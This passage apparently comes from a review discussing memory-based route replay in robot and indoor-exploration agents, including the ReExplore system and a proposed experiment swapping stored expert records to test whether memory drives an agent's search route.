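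The result may not carry over to household search. The robot's cameras usually show the objects it must handle, whereas a searching agent must decide where to look before it can see the object it needs. Yao and colleagues also didn't test a version told to repeat the stored positions, so it's unclear how much the instruction mattered.

In *ReExplore*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to indoor exploration. Their system turns each completed exploration into two paragraphs of general advice, leaving out details of the particular place, and retrieves advice from similar scenes and tasks. They report up to three times the success rate and efficiency of earlier methods with open models. However, the system also changed how the agent compares possible directions, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the stored advice. General advice can also become a habit, since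 an agent told to "check the cabinets first" would do so in every kitchen.

Route replay from memory would be easier to test than route replay from fine-tuning, because researchers can swap a record without retraining the model. They could run the agent twice in the same kitchen, once with a record of the expert searching the cabinets first and once with a record of the expert searching the shelves first. If the agent's first stops matched the record each time, the memory would be determining the route. Researchers could then add a clue that contradicts the record to see whether the agent can leave that route.
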